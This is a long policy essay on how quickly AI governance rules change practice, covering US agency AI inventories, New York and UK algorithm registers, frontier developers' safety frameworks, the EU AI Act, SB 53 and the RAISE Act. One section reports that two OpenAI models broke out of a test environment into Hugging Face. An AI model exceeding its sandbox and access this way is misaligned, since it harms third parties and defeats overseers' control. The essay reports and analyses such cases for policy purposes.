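Agencies' lists for 2025, mostly published from January 2026 onwards, contained more than 3,600 uses of AI, including 445 that the agencies called high-impact. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. One missing item is enough for a use to count towards that figure, as with the banks' eleven principles, so it isn't necessarily worse than the 2024 figures. Veterans Affairs' list, for example, has nine fields for safeguards. If agencies had an 80 percent chance of filling in each field, independently of the others, they would complete all nine for only about 13 percent of uses. Agencies may therefore have done most of the work, though the Brookings figure doesn't show that they did.

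The trade publication FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, Veterans Affairs reported the most progress. It filled in all nine fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including software that helps review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to pre-deployment.

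The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. The State Department retired one high-impact use that had been in a pilot, but its entries for the other two gave no information about appeals. NASA told FedScoop that its only high-impact use had proper safeguards, although its list showed that neither the monitoring plans nor the independent review was complete.

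Other agencies reclassified some of their high-impact uses as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with both of its deployed high-impact uses, which were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the same with a records-management system. The EPA's one remaining deployed high-impact use had not met all the requirements, so under the memo the agency should have stopped using it.

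Waivers were rare. In late 2025, FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) examined about 20 compliance plans and found no agency that said it had approved a waiver. By April 2026 the Department of Energy had waived the independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although the review was not mandatory because the department had classified the tool as not high-impact.

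The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had not posted updated lists and did not respond to FedScoop. Homeland Security had been in a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings did not accept this as an excuse, because agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

### Homeland Security's update in July

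Homeland Security published its update in July 2026, three months after the deadline. It had more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages and had generally filled in the safeguard fields. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) also found these changes, all but one of which made the department's duties lighter:

| System | Change | Explanation and safeguard entries |
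|---|---|---|
| Mobile identity checks for travellers | No longer high-impact | No reason; earlier safeguard entries deleted |
| Consular database used in visa screening | No longer high-impact | Department says it works as a search function and is not a principal basis for decisions |
| Licence-plate reader | Moved back to a pilot, though operational since September 2025 | No reason; safeguard entries, all "in progress", deleted |
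| "Hurricane Score" for immigrants awaiting a decision | Retired after more than seven years | – |
| Screening of job applicants' CVs | Retired after about six months | – |
| Airport security's "Answer Engine" | Raised to high-impact | Safeguard entries added; appeals "not applicable" |

The Hurricane Score rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. Retiring it may be the most important change in the table, but the department did not say why it did. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the tool had not helped as its users had hoped. If so, the deadline may have had little to do with the decision.

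The update also showed that the lists can be months out of date. Immigration officers had used a high-impact translation tool since June 2025, but the January list still classed it as pre-deployment. A count of deployed high-impact uses based on that list would have been too low.

### Which responses changed practice?

The agencies' responses fall into five groups:

| Response | Example | Evidence that practice changed |
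|---|---|---|
| Complied | Veterans Affairs, 90 uses | Moderate; the agency's own entries |
| Stopped the system | Homeland Security's Hurricane Score | Strong, if staff really stopped using it |
| Relabelled it | Energy's two Copilot uses | None from the label alone |
| Waived the duty | Los Alamos's search tool | None for the practice waived |
| Said nothing | Transportation, Commerce | None either way |

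Stopping a system is the easiest change to verify, because an inspector can check whether anyone still logs in. It also removes the risk from that system, though people may lose a useful tool. Moving a system back to the pilot stage is much weaker evidence that practice has changed, because a licence-plate reader relabelled as a pilot may still scan the same roads for the same officers.

Filled-in fields show that someone has at least considered the safeguards, but an entry on staff training is only the agency's own report. Veterans Affairs has probably changed some of its practice, since it withdrew four uses of AI instead of declaring them all compliant. It would be clearer how much had changed if someone had watched its doctors and checked, for example, whether they knew when to overrule the software.

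The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses of AI, but in September 2026 its inspector general found that it had no process for identifying them and had not convened its AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency's report was therefore weak evidence that it had no such uses. The inspector general also found that the agency had left off its list a pilot that flags pandemic relief loans as possibly fraudulent, which the inspector general considered a high-impact use. Managers disagreed, but the agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

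### When relabelling is a fair correction

Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists. Of those that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 were still high-impact under the new memo and 32 were not. The 32 included nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Only eight uses went from unflagged in 2024 to high-impact in 2025. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies also decided that 110 uses in the 2025 lists were not high-impact, although they had been presumed to be. That is about one for every four uses that agencies accepted as high-impact.

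Some of these decisions were surely right. Copilot mostly helps office staff with tasks such as writing emails and summarising documents, and few of those tasks decide anyone's rights. Labelling it high-impact would take up staff time that could go to testing a medical tool. If agencies were too cautious when they first applied the labels, we should also expect them to remove the high-impact label more often than they add it.

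In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, concluded in a memo that AI used to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the result, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). In OPM's *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee*, which accompanied the memo, an official wrote that agencies had been "overly cautious" about AI in hiring. An agency that relies on the memo's argument must still put its decision in writing, according to OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*.

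Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this conclusion. An AI system that assesses a candidate and recommends a decision will probably influence the outcome even if an official signs the decision. M-25-21 itself says that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, thinks "principal basis" is the wrong test, because it is much easier to tell whether an AI system played any part in a decision than whether it played the main part.

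OPM's argument also depends on officials having time for a real review. In October 2026 an IT manager at the Department of Agriculture said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after staffing cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He was talking about AI in general, not high-impact decisions. But an agency that is short of reviewers can't convincingly cite their independent judgement as a reason not to apply the safeguards.

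Health and Human Services shows how hard it is to judge a new label from outside. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* reports that the department labelled only two of its nearly 450 uses high-impact, compared with 59 percent at Veterans Affairs. In 2024 the department had flagged a tool for handling reports about the safety of children released from its care. The tool was to recommend which reports staff should deal with first. The 2025 list has a very similar tool, which the department decided was not high-impact. Its description says that it extracts facts from the reports and checks whether they are complete, but doesn't mention priorities. The lower label may be fair if the department removed the ranking, which would be a meaningful change, but it is also possible that staff still see a ranking and only the description has changed.

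Agencies could settle many such disputes by measuring how much their AI influences decisions. Suppose officials decide one random sample of cases without seeing the AI's recommendation and another after seeing it. If their decisions match the AI's recommendation in 70 percent of the first sample and 95 percent of the second, the AI is changing about a quarter of their decisions, and the agency should treat the use as high-impact. If the figures are 70 and 71 percent, the AI has little influence and the lower label is probably fair. The agency could publish both percentages with its decision on the label.

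Until agencies do this, a relabelling is most credible when the agency gives a specific reason and keeps the old safeguard entries. Homeland Security gave a reason for relabelling the consular database, so others can at least dispute it. It relabelled the traveller identity checks without giving a reason and deleted the record of its earlier work.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. It was the first law of its kind in the country, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year. It must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The law applied from 1 January 2023, but the city's Department of Consumer and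 Worker Protection did not begin to enforce it until 5 July.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is

30 ÷ 40 = 0.75.

The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can comply while publishing a poor result.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students check 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. At first sight this means that fewer than 5 percent of employers complied, but the true rate depends on how many of them used a tool that the law covers:

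| Share of the 391 employers using a covered tool | Employers that needed an audit | Share of those that published one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 92% |
| 10% | 39 | 46% |
| 50% | 196 | 9% |

Nobody outside the companies knows which row is closest to the truth. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's narrow definition, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can therefore decide, without having to tell anyone, that the law does not apply because its recruiters give a CV at least as much weight as the software's score. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance", because a missing audit could mean that the employer broke the law, used an exempt tool or used no tool.

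Employers also have a reason to read the definition narrowly. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, so an employer that publishes 0.75 gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation. Each day of use without an audit counts as a separate violation, so a year could in theory cost

365 × $1,500 = $547,500,

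but only if the city finds out.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforced its law on hiring software. The city relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years, which is not surprising because candidates can't complain about software they don't know an employer has used on them. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, operators misdirected three-quarters of them. The city had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors reviewed the same companies under the same law and found at least 17 possible violations. Most of the difference must therefore come from how the two reviews were done.

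Enforcement may now become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a department with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The alert suggests that lawyers take the department more seriously, but it doesn't show that more employers are auditing their tools.

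### Britain's register of algorithms

The UK government asks public bodies to use its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. Each record covers what the tool does, what data it uses, how people oversee it and its risks. The standard was voluntary from 2021, and the government made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024.

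Nine months after the standard became mandatory, the *Guardian* reported that no Whitehall department had registered a tool in that time. The government published a batch of 14 records in December 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in January 2025, some of them from bodies outside central government. The register has grown since then.

The number of records doesn't give a compliance rate, because there is no complete public list of the tools that should have a record. A low count might mean that departments used few such tools. In a 2023 National Audit Office survey, only 37 percent of 87 government bodies had deployed any AI. Even full compliance would be weak evidence of safety, because a department can accurately describe a tool that it has never tested properly.

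Under both the British standard and the New York law, the organisation decides whether a tool has enough influence to count, much as US federal agencies do under the "principal basis" test. But when a federal agency decides that a use on OMB's list is exempt, the use should still appear in the agency's public inventory, which is how analysts could count the 110 exclusions and question the reasons for them. A New York employer or a British department that makes the same decision doesn't have to publish anything. Both governments could fix this by requiring a short public statement for each tool an organisation considers exempt.

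## Safety frameworks and evaluations at companies that build AI

Several facts suggest that developers will adopt safety requirements faster than deployers. Only about a dozen companies build the most capable models. Most are young enough to have few legacy systems, and their engineers can write and run a new test within days. The companies also wrote many of the requirements themselves, so they didn't have to guess what a regulator wanted. But they compete to release models first, and they can change the rules they wrote for themselves.

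A safety framework lowers risk only if the developer runs the tests it committed to and changes a release when the results are bad. Publishing the framework comes first and is much easier. Publication, testing and a changed release can be years apart, and only publication is easy to date.

### Sixteen promises in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Samsung and the French developer Mistral, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. Each promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to explain how it would stay below them, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay below them (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). The companies were to publish their frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, 265 days after they signed.

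No government announced which companies had kept their commitments. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, France had shifted the Paris summit's focus towards innovation and investment, and companies presented their frameworks in hotels around the city. The Midas Project (2025), a small watchdog group, graded the sixteen companies on what they had made public. None got more than a B-, and six got an F. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, used the same grades in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) and counted six companies that fully met the commitments, four that partly met them and six that fell short.

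Ten of the 16 companies had apparently published something by the deadline. Several of them, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published in the last week or so. xAI published a draft on the final day and promised a finished version within three months, but took six months to produce it.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. Ten were among the original sixteen signatories, the same number that had published by the deadline ten months earlier. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, were among the four companies that signed later. The count is slightly uncertain because METR did not include IBM, which had summarised its existing practices, or Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In July 2026 Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu AI, still had not published a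 framework.

The original signatories seem to have either published by the deadline or not published at all, so an average lag for the ten that published would give no information about the other six.

Developers were no faster than US federal agencies at this stage. In 2024, 31 of 50 agencies (62 percent) published their AI compliance plans. Ten of the 16 Seoul signatories (63 percent) published safety frameworks, but three of those ten (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had done so before they signed. Of the other 13 signatories, seven (54 percent) published one. The tasks were different, and a good framework is harder to write than a compliance plan that repeats a memo. But the companies' small size and technical skill did not give them an obvious advantage.

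### What the documents promise

A company can follow its safety framework fully and still do little if the framework requires little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

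Those industries have had decades to develop their methods, so low scores are not surprising. A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies already promise. If one company copied the best existing commitment on each criterion, it would score 51 percent. The gap between this hypothetical company and the median varies a lot by subject:

| Subject | Best existing commitments combined | Median framework |
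|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as audits and who decides | 75% | 20% |
| Safeguards | 54% | 21% |
| Finding risks | 47% | 16% |
| Measuring risks and setting limits | 28% | 17% |

Even the best commitments on measuring risk are weak, probably because nobody yet knows how to quantify the chance that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Companies can improve governance without new science, for example by appointing a risk officer or involving their internal auditors this year. Yet only Anthropic documented anything like a dedicated risk officer, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. As with the banks' governance ratings, difficulty can't explain the whole gap.

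Vague wording also makes it hard to tell whether a company has complied. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise by discussing one. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful to the companies themselves than to outsiders trying to hold the companies to account. They scored only the documents, so a company with a thin framework may do more or less testing than it promises.

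### Running the tests

Developers report their tests in a system card or model card, which is usually published with the model. The most recent broad comparison of their practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded it. The experts chose their own weights within each subject, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic scored highest overall, with 2.66 on a scale where an A+ is 4.3.

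The table combines the experts' grades for testing with what the institute recorded about each company's framework:

| Company | Framework | Putting it into practice | Grade for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published | Mostly done | C+ |
| OpenAI | Published | In progress | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Published | In progress | C+ |
| Meta | Published | Mostly done | D+ |
| xAI | Published | In progress | D- |
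| Z.ai | Signed in Seoul, none published | – | F |
| Mistral | Signed in Seoul, none published | – | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | None published | – | F |
| DeepSeek | None published | – | F |

All five companies with a framework got a better grade for testing than the four without one. That suggests the frameworks reflect some real practice, though it does not show that they caused the testing. A company that cares about safety will probably both write a framework and run tests, and the experts could give little credit to a company that disclosed nothing. Two years after Seoul, three of the five companies were still putting their frameworks into practice. The third column is based at least partly on what companies told the institute, and it doesn't match the grades well. Meta reported that most of its framework was in operation, but the experts graded its testing lower than OpenAI's.

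The three leading companies test their main models for dangerous abilities, try hard to bring those abilities out, and let some outsiders test too. The experts still found three gaps:

- None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the experts assessed. In such a trial, one group of people attempts a dangerous task with the model's help and another attempts it without.
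- Almost no company had an independent party review its safety tests, and some outside testers were paid by the developer.
- OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

The timing of testing at OpenAI matters because a test can't prevent harm from use that has already happened. Staff may give a model access to code, data and computers long before the public can use it. Rules that count only the public release as deployment don't cover that period.

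The institute could not verify what companies said and had to assume that their official reports were true. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) had the same problem because it could use only public information. It scored sixteen companies on promises they made to the US government in 2023. The average was 53 percent, and the best score was OpenAI's, at 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where eleven scored zero, though some of those eleven may have had good security that they did not describe publicly. In an earlier check, one year after the first seven companies made their promises, *MIT Technology Review* found that companies had made progress on technical measures such as watermarks and on attacking their own models to find faults.

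Companies sometimes publish a model's safety report after releasing the model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available on 25 March 2025 and published the model card three weeks later, on 16 April. Google explained that the first release had been experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. The tests may have been done on time, but people were using the model for three weeks before anyone outside the company could examine the results and object. Calling the release "experimental" put off a safety duty while the system was in use, much as calling Homeland Security's licence-plate reader a "pilot" had done.

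### When a result changes a release

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is a well-documented case of a test leading to stronger safeguards. The company's policy required stricter safeguards for any model that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. After its tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached this level. It therefore released the model with the stricter safeguards, including filters against requests for help with such weapons and better protection against theft of the model.

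This requirement took about 20 months to change practice, counting from September 2023, when Anthropic published the first version of its policy. For most of that time there was nothing to do, because the company did not think any of its models was close to the threshold. Counted from the test result, the lag was close to zero, as the safeguards were running on the day of release. For a rule of the form "if a model can do this, then protect it in that way", it is more useful to measure the lag from when the condition is met. A forecaster who used the 20-month figure would mistake the time AI capabilities took to advance for slow compliance.

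Anthropic met the requirement on time partly because it had just made the requirement easier to meet. About a week before the release, it published version 2.2 of its policy, which narrowed the range of insiders it had to protect its models against.

A second case changed who could use a model. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown security flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic decided against releasing it without restrictions. A successor with safeguards, Fable 5, reached the public in June, according to the Future of Life Institute. Within days, the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to order the company to suspend it. The order came far faster than any action regulators have taken under a law written for AI safety, but it was not based on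 a published test that a developer could prepare for.

These cases show that test results can change a release, but not how often they do, because companies announce the cases where they acted and nobody lists the ones where they might have acted and didn't. The frameworks also leave room to ignore a result. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the tests. xAI has thresholds, but the experts found no procedure linking them to release decisions. A developer could provide better evidence by publishing every result near a threshold and the decision that followed.

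AI developers can move quickly once someone points out a gap. In October 2026, OpenAI reported in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it had extended monitoring of its own models after an outside review. Extending it took months, whereas banks and hospitals have often needed years to change their systems.

### Rules that their authors can rewrite

AI developers can revise their own safety frameworks and often do, whereas a bank can't change a Basel principle it fails to meet. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026. That is eight revisions in at most 39 months, or an average of at least one every five months. The card-security standard has been revised about once every 22 months.

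Companies can have good reason to revise their safety frameworks, because models change quickly and a rule from 2023 may cover the wrong dangers. The Seoul commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), let companies change their approach if they make the reasons public. Revisions should be judged by whether they weaken the requirements.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a central promise from its safety policy, which had committed it to stop training or releasing a model if the necessary safeguards were not ready, whatever its competitors did. Under version 3.0 of the policy, the company would only consider a delay, and its decision would depend partly on where its competitors stood.

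Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone for the company to stop if competitors were racing ahead. In its policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do research on the strongest models or influence how governments treat them. Anthropic also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added outside reviews of its risk reports and of whether it had followed its own procedures.

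The experts who graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute credited those checks and still ranked Anthropic's framework first, but one wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their promises to pause. In December 2025, METR had counted eight frameworks with conditions for halting development, half of them written by these four companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had a lasting replacement.

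Anthropic's argument is strongest when a pause would have to begin, because stopping alone may well achieve little if the company is sure that nobody will follow. But the promise to pause also had an effect before then. A company that must stop when its safeguards are late has a strong reason to build them early, and that reason is weaker once the company is allowed to continue anyway.

A pause that depends on competitors may also never start, because if every company waits for the others, no result will trigger it, however alarming. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all said they would support slowing down in some circumstances. Each wanted the other leading companies to stop at the same time, under terms that everyone could verify, and none offered to go first.

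Outside reviewers can catch smaller failures that would never have led to a pause, and a vague promise to pause that nobody could verify may have been worth less than it seemed. Whether it was a good idea to replace the promise with outside checks depends on how much the reviewers see and whether they publish what they find.

Rewriting a framework also distorts the measurement of lags. Suppose a company's framework says it will have outsiders test every model before release. In January the company releases a model without this testing. In February it changes "will" to "may", and in March an auditor finds that it complies. The measured compliance lag is two months, even though the testing never happened. An assessor can avoid this error by judging the company against the January text and recording the change as a lapse. Anthropic's version histories make this possible. It is harder for several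 other companies, as Stelling and colleagues found that some had weakened commitments without a clear explanation or a log of changes.

### European duties for general-purpose models

Laws now require some of what AI developers had promised voluntarily, and developers can't change these requirements themselves. The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, 386 days after the Act was published. All of these providers must document their models. Those with the most powerful models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

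The late technical standards caused less trouble here because the Commission had a substitute, a voluntary code of practice that providers can follow to show they meet their duties. The code came out only three weeks before those duties began to apply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. None of the three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's comparison took a public position on the code.

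Signatories with the most powerful models must send a safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, but they do not have to publish all of it. Mistral could therefore have sent the AI Office a framework without publishing it. This would satisfy the code but not the Seoul promise to publish one.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order changes and restrict access to the European market, and it can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The higher figure counts, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay

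0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, 22 days after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of the most powerful models had to answer extra questions. He describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. The requests are written on the assumption that companies used the year to prepare.

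This is quick compared with the first GDPR complaints, which took years. But a request for information is only the start of a case, and the AI Office had apparently not fined any model provider by early December. The office may also be understaffed. Its unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

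Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the EU's rules for general-purpose AI (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). This extra time should matter much less than it would for cars or hospital scanners, since developers replace their leading models every few months and few people will still be using one from early 2025 by then. Fast replacement is probably developers' biggest advantage over deployers, because a new rule reaches nearly all their products within a year or two without anyone having to modify the old ones.

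### The first tests of the new laws

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai). On 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it was "high time" for providers to get their models under control and that the Commission could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

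California's SB 53 had been in force for more than six months but did not apply to the incident, because it defines a reportable incident narrowly. For example, a loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, which a break-in at another company rarely does. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The Legislature had softened the bill after the industry lobbied against it (Winshell, 2025, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*). OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

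An earlier dispute, reported by *Fortune*, concerned the wording of OpenAI's framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53 by not applying extra safeguards against the model acting on its own, which the framework appeared to require for a model with that rating. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it did not think this one could do.

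OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether the model met the condition, though its interpretation may well be what its staff intended. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as violating a company's own framework. California's attorney general, who enforces the Act, had apparently brought no case under it by early December. Ziosi and colleagues say the state still has to settle which companies the policy should cover and how detailed a framework should be.

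The law may also push developers towards weaker promises. A company that commits to outside testing before every release can now break the law by skipping it, so it is legally safer to say only that it "may consider" outside testing. As the legal deadlines approached, the leading companies published fuller frameworks, but several also weakened their promises to pause.

Fines under SB 53 can't exceed $1 million per violation. If a safeguard would delay a release by two weeks and cost the developer $40 million in sales, paying a fine would be far cheaper than complying, even if the fine were certain. A large developer probably worries more about its reputation, or about how a violation would affect a later lawsuit.

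New York's RAISE Act is the next to apply. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, a legal lag of about a year:

| | EU duties on models | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Enforcement possible | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
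| Official action by early December 2026 | Requests for information | Apparently none | Not yet in effect |

Like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents. New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California normally allows 15 days. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish yearly reports. If that office compares what companies do with what they published, it could produce the first official figures on whether developers follow their own frameworks.

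## Forecasting the lag for AI safety requirements

Until New York or another regulator publishes such figures, anyone who wants to know when AI rules will change practice has to reason from older rules. The argument usually goes like this:

1. Past safety requirements took a known number of years to change practice.
2. AI requirements resemble past ones.
3. The same causes of delay, such as legacy systems and a shortage of skilled staff, affect AI requirements.
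4. Regulators will not enforce AI requirements more strictly.
5. AI requirements will therefore take about as many years.

The first four statements are all partly wrong. Some of the errors make the forecast lag too long and others make it too short, so correcting them widens the range of the forecast more than it shifts it.

### How long past requirements took

A reference class is the set of past cases from which someone draws a forecast for a new case. The choice of cases largely decides the answer:

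| Requirement | Change to be timed | Years from publication |
|---|---|---|
| US patching order, 2015 | Agencies fix 87% of critical flaws on time | At most about 2 |
| ECB guide on climate risk, 2020 | Far fewer banks lack the basics | 5 |
| Five US cancer-control guidelines | Half of eligible patients receive the care | Just under 8 on average |
| Bank risk-data principles, 2013 | Half of the banks comply fully | More than 9.4 |
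| US law on positive train control, 2008 | The system works on all the required track | 12.2 |
| Safety files for English health software, 2012 | Half of the tools have both files | More than 12 |

In two of the six rows, the change had not happened when observers last checked, so the data are censored and the range is not really known.

Censored cases are still useful if the forecaster treats them properly. Suppose five organisations must encrypt their records. Three finish after two, three and four years, and the other two are still working when a researcher stops watching after six. The average for the three that finished is three years, which is too low because it leaves out the slowest. Counting the other two as six years each raises the average to 4.2 years, which is still too low because both will take longer than six. But the median is four years, however long the last two take, because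 the third of the five finished then. A forecaster can find the median this way only once more than half of the organisations have finished.

Slow cases are also more likely to enter the reference class. Suppose governments issue 100 requirements every year, of which 80 take two years to change practice and 20 take ten. At any moment, 160 of the fast ones and 200 of the slow ones have yet to change practice. A researcher who picks one of these at random will pick a slow one 56 percent of the time, although only 20 percent of all requirements issued are slow. The average lag among the cases picked will be 6.4 years, while the average for all requirements issued is 3.6.

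Auditors and journalists add to this bias when they deliberately look for failures, as GAO did when it listed the worst federal computer systems. There is also some bias in the other direction. Nobody counted the missing safety files in England's health service for more than a decade, and organisations may be ignoring other requirements that nobody has thought to check.

### The same banks, three years or a hundred

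Only two of 31 banks complied fully by June 2022, so the data contain no median. A forecaster can still force one out by assuming that the same share of the remaining banks complies each year. With 29 of 31 banks left after 9.4 years, half would comply after

9.4 × ln 2 ÷ ln(31/29) ≈ 98 years,

or in about 2111. Nobody should believe this, but it is useful to see which assumptions produce it. The table repeats the calculation with other end points:

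| End point | Banks that reached it | Implied median |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance with all eleven principles in June 2022 | 2 of 31 | 98 years |
| Full compliance in any of the four assessments | At most 6 of about 31 | At least 30 years |
| At least "largely compliant" on data architecture, end of 2018 | 25 of 34 | 3 years |

Most of the difference arises because a bank needs top ratings on eleven principles at once to count in the top row, but only a reasonable rating on one principle to count in the bottom row.

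The top row is also based on the assumption that compliance lasts. But the Basel Committee (2023) wrote that all the banks, presumably including the two that complied, had more to do to "attain or sustain" full compliance. If firms lapse quickly enough, the share complying at any one time may never reach half. It would then be better to forecast what share will comply in a given year.

A constant yearly rate is also doubtful, because a bank replacing its data systems may show no progress for ten years and then finish all at once. With only two successes, the implied median could fall anywhere from about 27 to about 800 years by chance alone.

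The choice of end point also affects comparisons between industries. In a working paper, *Quantifying the Governance Lag*, Wedd (2026) puts the time from a failure to enforcement at about four months in nuclear safety and aviation, about seven years in medicines and finance, and more than 40 months so far in AI. The aviation figure measures the time from the Boeing 737 MAX's first fatal crash until regulators grounded the aircraft, four and a half months later. If it measured the time until US regulators cleared the corrected aircraft to fly again, in November 2020, it would be about two years.

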